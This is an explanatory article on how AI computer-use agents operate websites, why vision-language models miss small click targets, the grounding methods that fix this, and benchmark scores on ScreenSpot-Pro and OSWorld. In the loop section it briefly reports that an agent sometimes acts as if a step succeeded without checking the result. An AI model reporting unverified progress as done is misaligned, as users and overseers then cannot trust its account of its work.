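# Why web interfaces built for people slow AI agents, and whether the web will be redesigned for language models

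## What does an AI agent do when it uses a website?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through a screen, pointer and keyboard, as a person would. It can fill in a form, compare prices across several shops or change a setting in a desktop program, even if the software's developers never planned for agents to use it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer models for this work. The agent is built around a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. That text may be an answer to a question or an instruction such as "click at 512, 742".

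Designers laid out most web pages for people, who see the whole screen at once and move a pointer by hand. An agent uses the same pages less directly. Site owners, browser makers and AI companies now have to decide whether to change the pages or wait for agents to get better at using them.

### The loop

Google's Chrome team publishes a demonstration site for a restaurant, Le Petit Bistro, with an online reservation form. The form asks for a name, a phone number, a date, a time and the number of guests. Seating area and special requests are optional. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for four on Friday 11 December at half past seven.

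The model has no direct connection to the browser. In the arrangement that Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes for developers, an ordinary program sits between the two and does the physical work:

1. The program captures the page as a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request.
2. The model replies with an action, for instance a left click 640 pixels from the left edge and 310 from the top, where the date field is.
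3. The program carries out the click.
4. It waits for the page to react. Anthropic's sample code allows half a second.
5. It captures a new screenshot and sends that to the model, which chooses the next action.

The cycle repeats until the model replies in text without requesting another action, or until the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds, which guards against runaway costs. Google documents the same cycle for its Gemini models. The model chooses from a small set of actions. OpenAI lists click, double-click, scroll, type, wait, keypress, drag, move and screenshot.

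Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, formally describe the loop as a sequence of decisions. Given the user's intent *i*, the agent receives an observation *oₜ* at step *t* and chooses an action *aₜ* according to a policy, π(*aₜ* | *i*, *oₜ*, *hₜ*), where *hₜ* stands for all earlier actions and observations. The action moves the site from state *sₜ* to *sₜ₊₁*, and the agent receives a new observation, *oₜ₊₁*. Because the agent sees the site only through these observations, its information can be out of date. If another diner takes the half-past-seven table between two screenshots, the agent finds out only when it next looks. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes acts as if a step had succeeded without checking the result, and suggests prompting it to take a screenshot and evaluate the outcome after every step.

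The model can return several actions in one round, such as clicking the name field, typing the name and taking a screenshot. The program runs them in order and stops at the first failure, because later actions usually depend on earlier ones. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends letting the model write code, so that one call can contain several actions, loops and conditions. The model can batch actions only as far ahead as it can predict the page. It can fill three visible text boxes in one batch, but it has to wait for a list of free tables to appear before choosing one.

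Each screenshot also costs money. Providers usually charge by the token, the unit in which models read and write, and Anthropic estimates that one screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens.

### The same booking through three channels

In the walk-through above, the model works from a screenshot. Its vision encoder divides the screenshot into small squares called patches and turns them into a series of numerical vectors. The model then writes out a position in pixels, counted from the top left corner of the screenshot, and the program converts that position to the real screen if the two differ in size.

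A screenshot shows what a diner would see, including the photograph of the terrace, the grouping of the fields and the one large coloured button. In *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's advice to web developers, Kulikowski and More note that agents can use colour, size and proximity to judge importance, so a big "Delete" button will probably prompt more caution than a small "Help" link. The screenshot leaves out anything not displayed at that moment. If the guest count is in a closed drop-down list, the agent has to open the list and take another screenshot to learn that it stops at six. It also has to scroll to see the lower half of a long form. The screenshot doesn't show what a button will do, either.

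The page's code offers another way in. A browser keeps each page in memory as a tree of elements, the document object model or DOM, which scripts can read and change, as MDN's *Document Object Model (DOM)* explains in its reference for web developers. From the DOM the browser builds a shorter tree for screen readers, the software that reads pages aloud to blind people. This is the accessibility tree. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, an entry can hold a name, a description, a role (button, link, list) and a state (ticked, collapsed). An agent can receive this tree as text. In the format of Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, part of the bistro's form might look like this:

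```
textbox "Full name" [ref_1]
textbox "Phone number" [ref_2]
combobox "Guests" [ref_5]
button "Request reservation" [ref_8]
```

The model outputs a command to click ref_8, and the program finds the matching element and clicks it, so the model doesn't have to work out the button's position. If a banner loads late and pushes the form down the page, the reference still leads to the button, while a pixel coordinate from the last screenshot would now land on something else. Anthropic also says that reading the tree of a typical page often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot.

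The accessibility tree often has no useful entry for video, for interfaces that a script draws on a blank canvas, or for frames that load from another site, so a restaurant's booking widget may be missing from the tree if it comes from an outside company. Bad markup also causes problems. Kulikowski and More give the example of a generic box, a `<div>`, that a developer has styled and scripted to work as a button. An agent reading the DOM may find only a box. The full DOM holds more than the accessibility tree, but much of the extra material is only for drawing the page, and Lù and colleagues put the largest DOM trees at over a million tokens.

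The remaining channel bypasses the form. An application programming interface, or API, lets one program call another with structured requests. A structured tool is a named function with defined inputs that a site or program offers for an agent to call. Le Petit Bistro has one, and Ora's *french-bistro*, an entry in a directory of such sites, gives its definition. The whole booking becomes a single call:

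```
book_table_le_petit_bistro
  name:   "Ana Ruiz"
  phone:  "(555) 010-0199"
  date:   "2026-12-11"
  time:   "19:30"
  guests: "4"
```

The definition lists the permitted values, so the model has the six-guest limit and the four seating areas (main dining room, terrace, private booth and bar) before it acts. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, using the example of scheduling a meeting in Google Calendar. An agent with API access can create the event in one call, while an agent using the graphical interface opens the site, navigates the calendar, fills in the fields and clicks to confirm.

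A tool exposes only what its developer chose to include. An agent using a booking tool won't see a notice beside the form that the kitchen closes early on Fridays unless someone included that information in the tool's description or reply. If the site offers a tool for making a booking but none for moving one, the agent must go back to the page. Zhang and colleagues say the main advantage of using the graphical interface is that an agent can act on any visible element. They also point out that a user can watch an agent click through a form and step in, whereas an API call usually happens out of sight.

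Tools need a common format if every agent is to use them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is one such format, and servers use it to offer structured tools and data to AI models. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Its developer kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). WebMCP, which Chrome for Developers (2026) describes as a proposed web standard, lets an open web page register such tools itself.

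In practice, agents combine these channels. With Anthropic's browser tool, Claude clicks elements by reference when the page's accessibility tree is usable, and otherwise uses screenshots and coordinates.

### What a person gets from a glance

People take in a lot about a web page before they read any of it, usually without noticing. Jahanian, Keshvari and Rosenholtz (2018), in *Web pages*, measured this by showing university students screenshots of unfamiliar sites for 120 milliseconds, about half as long as the eye typically pauses on one spot. The students then chose the type of page from ten categories, such as news, shopping and tourism. They were right 47% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers flipped the lettering upside down to make it unreadable, a new group was still right 43% of the time, so most of the information must have come from layout, images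 and general appearance. In another test, students had to say whether the menu ran along the top or down the left side, and they were right 84.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These judgements were coarse, and the students were young, practised web users, but visitors use such judgements to decide where to look next.

Page design depends on this ability. *Info and Relationships*, a document from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, lists some of the cues: headings in larger, bolder type, form fields in groups that share a label, and a background colour that ties related items together. It explains an accessibility rule that requires sites to provide the same structure in code or text, because a screen reader cannot convey it otherwise. An agent that reads only the code has the same difficulty. If the bistro marked its compulsory fields only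 with red labels, a sighted diner would probably understand, but the accessibility tree would not show which fields were compulsory.

A vision-language model receives the colours and layout in a screenshot, but it can't look again as easily as a person can. A person sees a list open while still pressing the mouse button, and can glance back at the date without effort. The agent gets another still image only after the program has captured and sent one, and then the model has to process it. Designers have long assumed that looking takes no effort, so they put options in menus and reveal details when the pointer passes over them. Kulikowski and More call such pages "functionally broken for agents". That seems too strong, as agents can hover, open menus and look again, but every hidden detail may require another round of capture and processing.

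### Where a booking can go wrong

People who say AI agents are bad at using websites often conflate three separate difficulties: clicking the right spot, knowing what to do, and working quickly and cheaply.

Researchers use "grounding" to mean finding the place on the screen that an instruction refers to. Given "click the 7:30 slot", the agent must produce a point inside that slot, not the 7:00 slot beside it. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* treats click accuracy as the foundation of everything else, since a form stays empty if the clicks miss its fields. According to Anthropic's troubleshooting advice, clicks that all fall to one side of their targets usually mean the surrounding program has failed to convert screenshot positions to screen positions. Clicks that narrowly miss suggest a tiny target or an image that lost detail when the program shrank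 it. Clicks on the wrong element altogether tend to come from an ambiguous instruction or similar elements nearby.

An agent that clicks in exactly the right place may still find that the bistro has no table at half past seven and offers six o'clock or a quarter past nine instead. The agent then has to decide whether to take one of these, try another day or ask the user. Structured tools don't remove the need for this judgement, and they can add small problems. The listed definition of the bistro's tool describes the date only as a string of text, with no format, so the model must work out whether to write the day or the month first. The consultation-booking example in Google Chrome Labs' *Agents use tools, not scraping* avoids this problem by specifying a date format.

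Test results depend on how testers count unfinished tasks. Binary completion is the share of tasks that an agent finishes in full. A partial score is the average share of each task's checkpoints that the agent passes. An agent that fills in every field of a restaurant booking form but never submits it gets no credit under binary completion and perhaps most of the credit under a partial score, even though it hasn't booked a table.

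Neither measure includes the agent's running time or cost. An agent can click accurately and choose well but still need many rounds of capturing the screen, sending the image and waiting for a response to complete a form that takes a person a minute. Anthropic lists latency as a limitation separate from errors in coordinates, and recommends computer use for work where speed is not critical, such as gathering information in the background or testing software. Errors also add to the delay, because a missed click requires at least one more round. Checking each step catches mistakes but adds rounds even when nothing has gone wrong.

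## Why is it hard for a vision model to hit an exact pixel?

Small targets leave little room for error. In ScreenSpot-Pro, a common test of clicking in professional software, a model picks one point on the screenshot for each instruction, which is correct if it falls inside the target's box. *RankGround* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured those boxes and found that the median icon was 26 pixels wide and 24 high, or about 0.014% of the screenshot's area.

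A person moves the pointer towards an icon and corrects the movement on the way. A vision-language model usually outputs one pair of coordinates, with no pointer in view. Before that, the screenshot is resized, divided into patches and encoded. The exact position can get lost at any of these steps or when the model outputs the coordinates.

### From the screen to a grid of patches

Suppose an agent has to click a toolbar icon 16 pixels wide on a screen 3,840 pixels wide. According to Anthropic, Claude models older than version 4.7 accept images up to 1,568 pixels on the long side, and the service shrinks larger ones by default. Shrinking a screenshot of the full screen to that limit divides every length by about 2.45 (3,840/1,568), so the icon ends up about 6.5 pixels wide.

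The vision encoder then cuts the smaller image into patches of 28 by 28 pixels. Each patch covers about 69 by 69 pixels of the original screen (28 × 2.45 ≈ 69). The icon fills roughly a twentieth of its patch, and the rest may hold several neighbouring icons. The encoder represents all of them with the same vector.

A widescreen display loses slightly more resolution because the older models also accept at most 1,568 patches. An image of 1,568 by 882 pixels would need 56 × 32, or 1,792, so Anthropic's published resizing code shrinks a 16:9 screen to about 1,456 pixels wide.

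Many newer models accept larger images. Claude models from 4.7 onwards take up to 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 patches. OpenAI allows up to 30,000 patches per image, with lower limits for some models and settings. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Lens*, worked out the limits of several models by sending larger and larger test images until the token count stopped rising. Applied to a screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, the limits give these results:

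| Model | Most patches | Patch side (pixels) | Screen width after resizing | Width of a 16-pixel icon | Screen pixels across one patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude before 4.7 | 1,568 | 28 | about 1,456 | 6.1 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 1,024 | 42 | about 1,790 | 7.5 | 90 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 4,784 | 28 | 2,576 | 10.7 | 42 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 7,923 | 28 | about 3,320 | 13.8 | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10,000 | 32 | 3,840 | 16 | 32 |
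| GPT-6.1-Sol | 30,000 | 32 | 3,840 | 16 | 32 |

The size of the image a model receives can depend on the service as well as the model. Fu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 through a coding subscription that shrank images to 2,000 pixels on the long side, smaller than the maximum in Anthropic's documentation.

Across eight models, direct clicks hit only 7% of the targets that covered less than half a patch, compared with about 60% of those that covered a whole patch or more. Shrinking the screenshot is one cause, but a model can also miss a small target at full size. GPT-6.1-Sol receives a 4K screenshot at full size, yet it missed a 23-pixel-square "Chip planner" icon on all three attempts, then hit it on all three after the researchers enlarged the screenshot 1.5 times. Enlarging a picture adds no detail, but it stretched the icon to about 35 pixels, slightly wider than one of the model's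 32-pixel patches. This is only one icon, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### From patches to written digits

After encoding, a small adapter network converts the patch vectors into a form the language model can process along with the instruction. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. UI-TARS 1.5, a model trained to operate computers, produces commands such as click(154,154), in which every digit is a separate token.

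*GUI-Actor* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that writing out coordinates is a poor way to point. Nothing in the design ties the number 154 to the patch at that position, so the model has to learn the connection from examples. It also has to find an exact pixel using vectors that each describe a whole square of the image. The usual training method makes this harder because it compares digits and ignores distance. If the correct horizontal position is 310, an answer of 309 has two wrong digits but misses by one pixel, while 910 has one wrong digit but misses by 600.

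Training labels can mislead the model. Suppose the bistro's "Request reservation" button is 200 pixels wide and 40 high, and the training data gives its centre, (310, 520), as the correct answer. A click at (370, 515) would submit the form, but training penalises it because the digits differ from the label. Wu and colleagues point out that training on a single point penalises every deviation, even a reasonable one. The model learns to reproduce one arbitrary point from a label that omits the button's edges, which determine whether a click works.

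Some of the weakness probably comes from earlier training on pictures with captions. A caption such as "a booking form with a green button" stays true if the button moves 40 pixels, so this training does little to make an encoder preserve exact positions. *GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) cites work by Kamath and colleagues in which models did well at captioning but poorly at telling left from right. *Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, a paper on UI-TARS by Neo, Zheng and colleagues, cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that models can maintain their performance when researchers randomly scramble the visual tokens. Such models can't be relying much on where things are. These findings support the captioning explanation, although neither measured clicks on a screen.

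### Where UI-TARS loses the target

Neo and colleagues gave the seven-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS 1.5 about the easiest clicking task possible. Each image showed one coloured square on a plain grey background, and the instruction was to click on the square, which it identified by colour. The images were 476 pixels square and divided exactly into 17 by 17 patches, one of which the coloured square filled. Five colours in 289 positions made 1,445 images.

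The model clicked the correct patch in 413 images, one patch too low in 837, and two patches too low in 76. The error rate was 71%, although the paper's abstract gives it as about 50%.

The researchers looked inside the model for the cause of these misses, since tiny icons and crowded toolbars can't explain them. They trained probes, which are simple linear models that estimate a quantity from the activations at a given layer. Around layer 14, probes recovered the square's true position with an average error of less than 10 pixels. The square extended 14 pixels from its centre in each direction, so a point that far off would usually still land on it. Probes for the coordinates the model went on to write were less accurate, with an average error of 16 to 20 pixels.

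The researchers also ran the model on two images with the square in different places, copied activations from the first run into the second, and measured how far this pushed the first digit towards the answer for the first image. Apart from the last step before the digits, the strongest effects came in layers 21 to 25, at the marker that opens the coordinates. Those layers come after the ones where the probes found the true position most accurately. In the last two layers, the model's confidence in its chosen digits rose sharply even when they were wrong, so an agent could not have relied on low confidence to flag a mistake.

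Neo and colleagues conclude that the middle layers hold an accurate position and that the late layers turn it into a wrong answer. They suggest that the model may have learned a downward shift from real interfaces, where a text box often sits under its label, but they did not test this. A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not have been using it. The copying experiment, as described, used one pair of images. The study tested one model from 2025 on an artificial task, so its 71% figure is weak evidence of error rates on real pages.

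### Training on more labelled elements

Developers can give a model many more examples of where things are on a screen. A grounding dataset pairs screenshots with instructions and records a box around each target. One screenshot can supply dozens of examples, and software can often collect the boxes without human labelling.

Mittal, Mittal and colleagues built such a collector for the code editor VS Code in *See, Point, Refine* (2026). It moves the text cursor through a file one character at a time, reads the cursor's position from the editor's page code and stores it with a screenshot, so every gap between characters becomes a labelled target. Fine-tuning on cursor data raised a small model's accuracy at placing the cursor where instructed from 3.1% to 41.6%. The model was Qwen 3.5 9B.

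Fu and colleagues list scores for several base models and for versions that other teams had trained further on interface data. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 49.9%, and MAI-UI-8B, which was built on it, scored 65.7%. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scored 53.7%, and UI-Venus-1.5, which was built on that model, scored 69.6%.

Developers pay for this training once, and it doesn't have to slow down each click. Fan and colleagues timed MAI-UI-8B at 468 milliseconds per target, compared with 814 for Qwen3-VL-8B. But MAI-UI-8B scored only 54.6% in their test, 11 points below what Fu and colleagues report for the same model and benchmark. Test conditions can evidently change a score by almost as much as the training does, so it is safest to compare scores within a single study.

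### Pointing at patches

Wu and colleagues got rid of the digits. Their model, GUI-Actor, writes a special pointing token where the coordinates would go. An added part of the network, the action head, then compares that token's vector *z* with a vector *zᵢ* for each patch and gives the patch a score:

αᵢ = *z* · *zᵢ* / √*d*

Here *d* is the length of the vectors. A softmax function converts the scores into shares that add up to one, which produces a map of where the target probably is on the screen.

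During training, every patch that overlaps the target's box counts as correct. If a button covers six patches, the ideal answer gives each of them a sixth of the total and the other patches nothing. The model therefore learns the extent of the button without being trained to favour any one part of it.

The map can contain several plausible places, so a second, smaller model can check them in order of score. Each check is a separate run in which the model receives the screenshot with a red circle around one candidate and judges whether the circle marks the right element. On ScreenSpot-Pro, it checks up to 20 candidates and accepts the first for which its confidence exceeds 95%.

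GUI-Actor's seven-billion-parameter version scored 44.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro without the checker, compared with 38.1% for UI-TARS-72B, a model about ten times its size. Its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 26.8% in the comparison by Fu and colleagues. The 17.8-point gain over the base model comes partly from the new way of pointing and partly from training on about a million screenshots.

A model that doesn't write coordinates as digits isn't necessarily faster, either. *PixelOne* (Tian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) timed two later models built on similar ideas, GUI-AIMA-3B and V2P-7B, at 2.1 and 2.5 seconds per target. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, which writes its coordinates as text, took 1.1 seconds on the same hardware. Scoring whole patches also doesn't determine where to click inside a patch. If a patch covers 69 screen pixels and the icon covers 16, the model can choose the correct patch and still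 miss the icon.

### Cropping and enlarging

An agent can also look again at a smaller part of the screen. The GUI-Lens method does this with ordinary vision-language models and no extra training:

1. A text reader and an element detector list the words and controls they find in the screenshot, with their positions.
2. The model receives the screenshot, the instruction and this list, and chooses a region that should contain the target.
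3. The program marks the region, and the same model checks whether the target is inside. If it isn't, the search starts again from the full screen.
4. The program crops and enlarges the region, and the model either chooses a smaller region or proposes a click, which it also checks.

The program then converts the click back to screen coordinates. Suppose the crop starts 1,920 pixels from the left of the screen and is enlarged to twice its size. A click 600 pixels from the left of the enlarged crop is then 1,920 + 600/2, or 2,220, pixels from the left of the screen. A four-pixel error in the enlarged crop becomes a two-pixel error on the screen.

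Earlier zooming methods often centred the crop on the model's first guess, so a bad guess could leave the target out altogether. GUI-Lens only needs a region that contains the target somewhere. Fu and colleagues measured these results on ScreenSpot-Pro:

| Model | Largest image (megapixels) | Direct click | With GUI-Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.65 | 7.5% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.81 | 26.6% | 72.9% |
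| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.25 | 57.4% | 82.3% |
| MiniMax-M3.1 | 4.07 | 45.9% | 78.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 6.21 | 18.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.24 | 74.8% | 87.9% |

Most of the gain came from the cropping. Without it, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell by 61.7 points and GPT-5.5's by 10.4 points on a sample of 300 instructions. Without the list of words and controls, DeepSeek's score fell by 14 points and GPT-5.5's by only one.

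The full procedure can involve many model calls, but a short version gives a strong model most of the benefit. When GPT-5.5 used at most two crops and no checking, its accuracy rose by 10.3 points, and each click took 1.27 times as long as a direct one. Cropping helps much less when the model already receives enough detail. On OSWorld-G, another clicking test, which uses ordinary 1080p screenshots, MiniMax-M3.1 gained 1.5 points.

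Fan and colleagues reduced the computation in a different way, by having a smaller model choose the region. Their system, RankGround, always uses the same nine crops. Each is half as wide and half as high as the screen, and neighbouring crops overlap by half. A two-by-two division without overlap would cut through some targets. Only 93% of ScreenSpot-Pro targets fit entirely inside one of its quarters, compared with 99.75% for the nine overlapping crops.

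RankGround uses a two-billion-parameter model to score nine crops of the screenshot by how likely each is to contain the target, then passes only the highest-scoring crop to the main model. Scoring the nine crops together takes about 145 milliseconds. With UI-Venus-1.5-8B as the main model, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 58.9% to 71.0%, and the time per target rose from 480 to 625 milliseconds. MVP, which runs the main model on several crops, reached 70.9% but took about four seconds. Across six main models, RankGround raised accuracy by 12 to 19 percentage points.

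If the small model chooses the wrong crop, the main model cannot find the target. This happened for 5.5% of text targets and 19.9% of icons. It was most common in Origin, a graphing program with rows of similar chart symbols, where the small model chose the wrong crop 41.9% of the time. When the main model tried the best two crops and kept the answer it was more confident in, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 64.0%, and with three crops it fell to 56.9%. On ScreenSpot-V2, an easier test where direct clicks already succeeded 96.3% of the time, RankGround lowered accuracy by about one point.

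### Marking the guess and trying again

Several research groups have given models feedback similar to what people get from watching the pointer. Mittal and colleagues tested models on placing a text cursor in VS Code, often between two particular characters. If a model's first answer missed, they marked the spot it had chosen with a red cross and had it try again. With a prompt written for cursor placement, GPT-5.4 was right 20.6% of the time on its first try and 38.1% after the second.

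The method helped other models far less. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.3% to 5.1% under the same prompt, even though its misses were closer to the target on average than GPT-5.4's. Under the simplest prompt, GPT-5.4 did not improve. The test had only 257 items. It also had no comparison group that tried again without the cross, so some of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

The bigger problem is that the program had the correct answer and asked for a second try only after a miss. An agent on a real website gets no such signal before it clicks. It has to decide whether the mark is in the right place, and it might move a correct guess to a wrong one.

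Other methods leave that decision to the model. *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (2025) trained a model to move a visible cursor until it judged that the cursor was on the target or ran out of moves. In *LookAgain*, by Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), the model marks its guess and examines an enlarged view of that spot before revising. Training rewards it only if the final position is correct. *Chain-of-Ground* (2025) needs no extra training and feeds each guess back to the model for refinement. Fan and colleagues report that it reached 68.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro with three model calls per target.

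### Choosing a pixel in one pass

Tian and colleagues tried to get the accuracy of a search without its long running time. Their model, PixelOne, takes the screenshot at full resolution, with a border added if needed so that the image divides evenly into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The model scores every patch against the instruction and selects the best. A second, small network then scores the 1,024 pixels inside that patch, and the highest-scoring pixel becomes the click location. The model encodes the image only once and doesn't write the coordinates as digits.

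The searching happens during training. A "teacher" model first learns to find targets in three rounds, choosing a row and a column from a coarse grid and then from finer grids over enlarged crops. PixelOne starts as a copy of the teacher's network and is trained on both the target's box and the probabilities the teacher assigned to the regions it searched. At the larger of two model sizes, the teacher took 2.9 seconds per target and averaged 80.1% over four clicking tests. The fully trained PixelOne-Pro, which also learned from far more data, took 0.43 seconds and averaged 83.8%.

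The researchers also had to change how training scored the final choice. Suppose ten pixels inside a button each have a probability of 0.09 and one pixel outside has 0.10. The model has put 90% of its probability on the button, but the single most likely pixel is outside it, so the click misses. A training score that rewards the total inside the box barely notices this. Tian and colleagues instead compared each chosen target pixel *k* with all the wrong pixels *v* in the same patch, using their scores *z*:

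ℓₖ = log(1 + Σᵥ exp(*zᵥ* − *zₖ*))

The penalty is small only if the target pixel scores higher than every wrong pixel. This change alone added 4.1 points on ScreenSpot-Pro in a comparison where the choice of patch stayed the same.

Processing large screens at full resolution still takes time. PixelOne-Pro averaged 0.85 seconds per target on ScreenSpot-Pro, and the slowest 5% of targets took more than 2.5 seconds. GUI-Swift-4B, which shrinks large screenshots, took only 0.12 seconds per target across the four tests, but its accuracy averaged 62.6%.

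### Is the encoder to blame, or the later layers?

The best evidence that the encoder contributes to missed clicks comes from targets smaller than a patch, like the "Chip planner" icon. But patch size can't be the whole explanation. Fu and colleagues found that GUI-Lens recovered about 30 points at every target size, including targets that already covered more than one patch. They also found that GLM-5.3-Flash clicked far less accurately than Claude Opus 4.7 without help, even though it received almost three times as many pixels.

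To find out what makes cropping useful, Fu and colleagues fitted a formula to results from eight models:

predicted gain = 0.31(*C* − *D*)*K* + (1 − *D*)(0.16*R* + 0.17(1 − *b*))

*D* indicates whether the direct click hit the target. *C* indicates whether the target was inside a window around that click a quarter the size of the screen, and *K* indicates whether the model could pick out the target among eight enlarged candidates. *R* rises by about one for each tenfold increase in the tokens the model uses for reasoning. *b* is the limit on image size, ranging from 0 for the smallest limit in the study to 1 for no shrinking.

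When a model narrowly misses a target it can recognise, the formula puts the chance of a rescue at 79% (0.31 + 0.48) if the image isn't shrunk and the model uses about 1,000 reasoning tokens. The smallest image limit adds another 17 points, because cropping then also restores lost detail. Shrinking therefore matters, but removing the reasoning term raised the formula's average error from 3.3 to 12.5 points, more than removing any other term did. With only eight models and this many terms, the exact weights could easily change if different models were chosen.

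Several results suggest that the problem arises in the later layers. UI-TARS held the position of the coloured square in its middle layers and still clicked below it. Wu and colleagues left the whole base model unchanged, including its encoder, and trained only GUI-Actor's action head, about 100 million parameters. With the checker added, this version performed about as well as the best earlier models, so the base model must already have held much of the necessary position information. The scoring change in PixelOne also supports this, because more clicks landed even though the encoder stayed fixed and the share of probability inside the target hardly changed, at about 77%.

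With enough suitable training, a model can evidently learn to convert positions into numbers well. In the comparison by Tian and colleagues, UI-Venus-2-9B, which writes its coordinates as text, had the highest average, 85.0%. It took 0.58 seconds per target, somewhat longer than PixelOne-Pro.

Jahin and Parvez tested whether models misunderstand the instruction instead. They wrote 994 instructions in pairs that differed only in a spatial relation, such as whether the button was to the left or right of a reference element. None of the 19 models exceeded 32% accuracy. Depending on the model, 60% to 92% of answers missed both possible targets, so most errors did not come from choosing the wrong one. When the researchers marked both targets on the image, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 30% to 87%. The marks made the targets easier to find and also spared the model from writing coordinates, so this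 result is consistent with a fault in either step.

A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same data, fixing the encoder in one and letting it change in the other. Tian and colleagues came close to this with a 4B model, which scored 55.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro with a fixed encoder and 68.1% when they trained the whole network. But the second version also had two and a half times as many training targets and changes to its attention layers, so the 12.8-point difference does not measure how much a better encoder would add.

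## How accurately do agents now click, drag and read pages?

By September 2026 the best model hit 93% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro without cropping or enlarging the screenshot. Far fewer studies measure dragging and reading, and most of them tested older models.

### Clicking in professional software

Li, Meng and colleagues built the *ScreenSpot-Pro* test from high-resolution screenshots of professional software. It has 1,581 instructions, each with one target. Their *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* (2025) lists 23 applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD, MATLAB and Excel, plus general screens from Windows, macOS and Linux. The targets include 977 pieces of text and 604 icons. Every instruction counts equally in the overall score, so MATLAB, with 93 instructions, affects it nearly three times as much as Unreal Engine, with 35.

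Early scores were low. *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?* (Jandial, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 18.9% for OS-Atlas-7B, from 2024, and 36.6% for OpenAI's Operator agent, from 2025. OpenAI's launch page for the much newer *GPT-6 Astra* lists 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Sol missed about 365 of the 1,581 targets, and Astra missed about 115. OpenAI took each model's best result at any effort setting, so clicks may be less accurate at faster settings.

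All three models worked without tools. A model with tools can crop and enlarge the screenshot before it answers, which raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 points in the GUI-Lens study. LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot Pro*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists GPT-5.2 at 86.3%. This is higher than the newer GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but the two are comparable only if GPT-5.2 also worked without tools.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and promises better computer use in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, also covers Gemini 4 Carbon but omits ScreenSpot-Pro. Perhaps developers find the test less useful now that the best model misses so few targets.

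### Finishing whole desktop tasks

A ScreenSpot-Pro item ends after one click on a still image. In each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, an agent has to finish a task in a running operating system, and a script then checks the result. In July 2025 the OSWorld team published OSWorld-Verified, a version with ambiguous tasks repaired.

People completed 72.4% of the tasks. That baseline goes back to the original version, before the repairs, so it is only a rough comparison. GPT-5.4 passed it in March 2026 with 75.0%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, shows how quickly scores rose for models that used only the screen, pointer and keyboard and had up to 100 steps:

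| Date of result | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 80.7% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

An agent from the company Intelligence Indeed reached 90.2% in July 2026, but it could also write code, which lets an agent skip some of the clicking.

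Small differences between the leaders don't mean much. One percentage point is fewer than four tasks, and most entries come from a single run. Holo3's two runs had a standard deviation of 2.2 points. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 85.0%, a figure from Anthropic's own report that is one point below the official result. The lead over the human baseline is much larger than these differences.

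OSWorld-Verified scores each task as either completed or not, while the newer OSWorld 2.1 gives partial credit, so percentages from the two benchmarks measure different things. Anthropic reports 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1.

### One button, seventeen descriptions

Each ScreenSpot-Pro target comes with one instruction, but a user might refer to the same button as "Pictures", "the icon between Table and Online Pictures" or "the second item under Illustrations".

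Jandial and colleagues tested how much this matters. They chose one element in each of 100 Windows screenshots, favouring elements that a model might confuse with their neighbours. They used GPT-4.1 to describe each element by its appearance, position and surroundings, then checked the descriptions by machine and by hand. This left 1,712 instructions, about 17 for each element.

Operator clicked outside 13.5% of the targets, the lowest miss rate among 12 models. UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed 20.6% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 41.2%. The models ranked differently on ScreenSpot-Pro. OS-Atlas-7B scored nine points lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B there, but missed only 30.0% of the targets here. When the researchers varied only the phrasing, Operator's miss rate was about 3%, so the models had more trouble with what a description referred to than with its wording.

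Unlike in the previous section, cropping didn't help. UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed 33.2% of the targets when the image was cropped around them. The selection of targets had favoured large, clearly visible elements, so enlarging them added little, and a crop can remove the surroundings that a description refers to. Placing the application in a smaller window on a desktop background made every model less accurate and raised Operator's miss rate to 33.1%.

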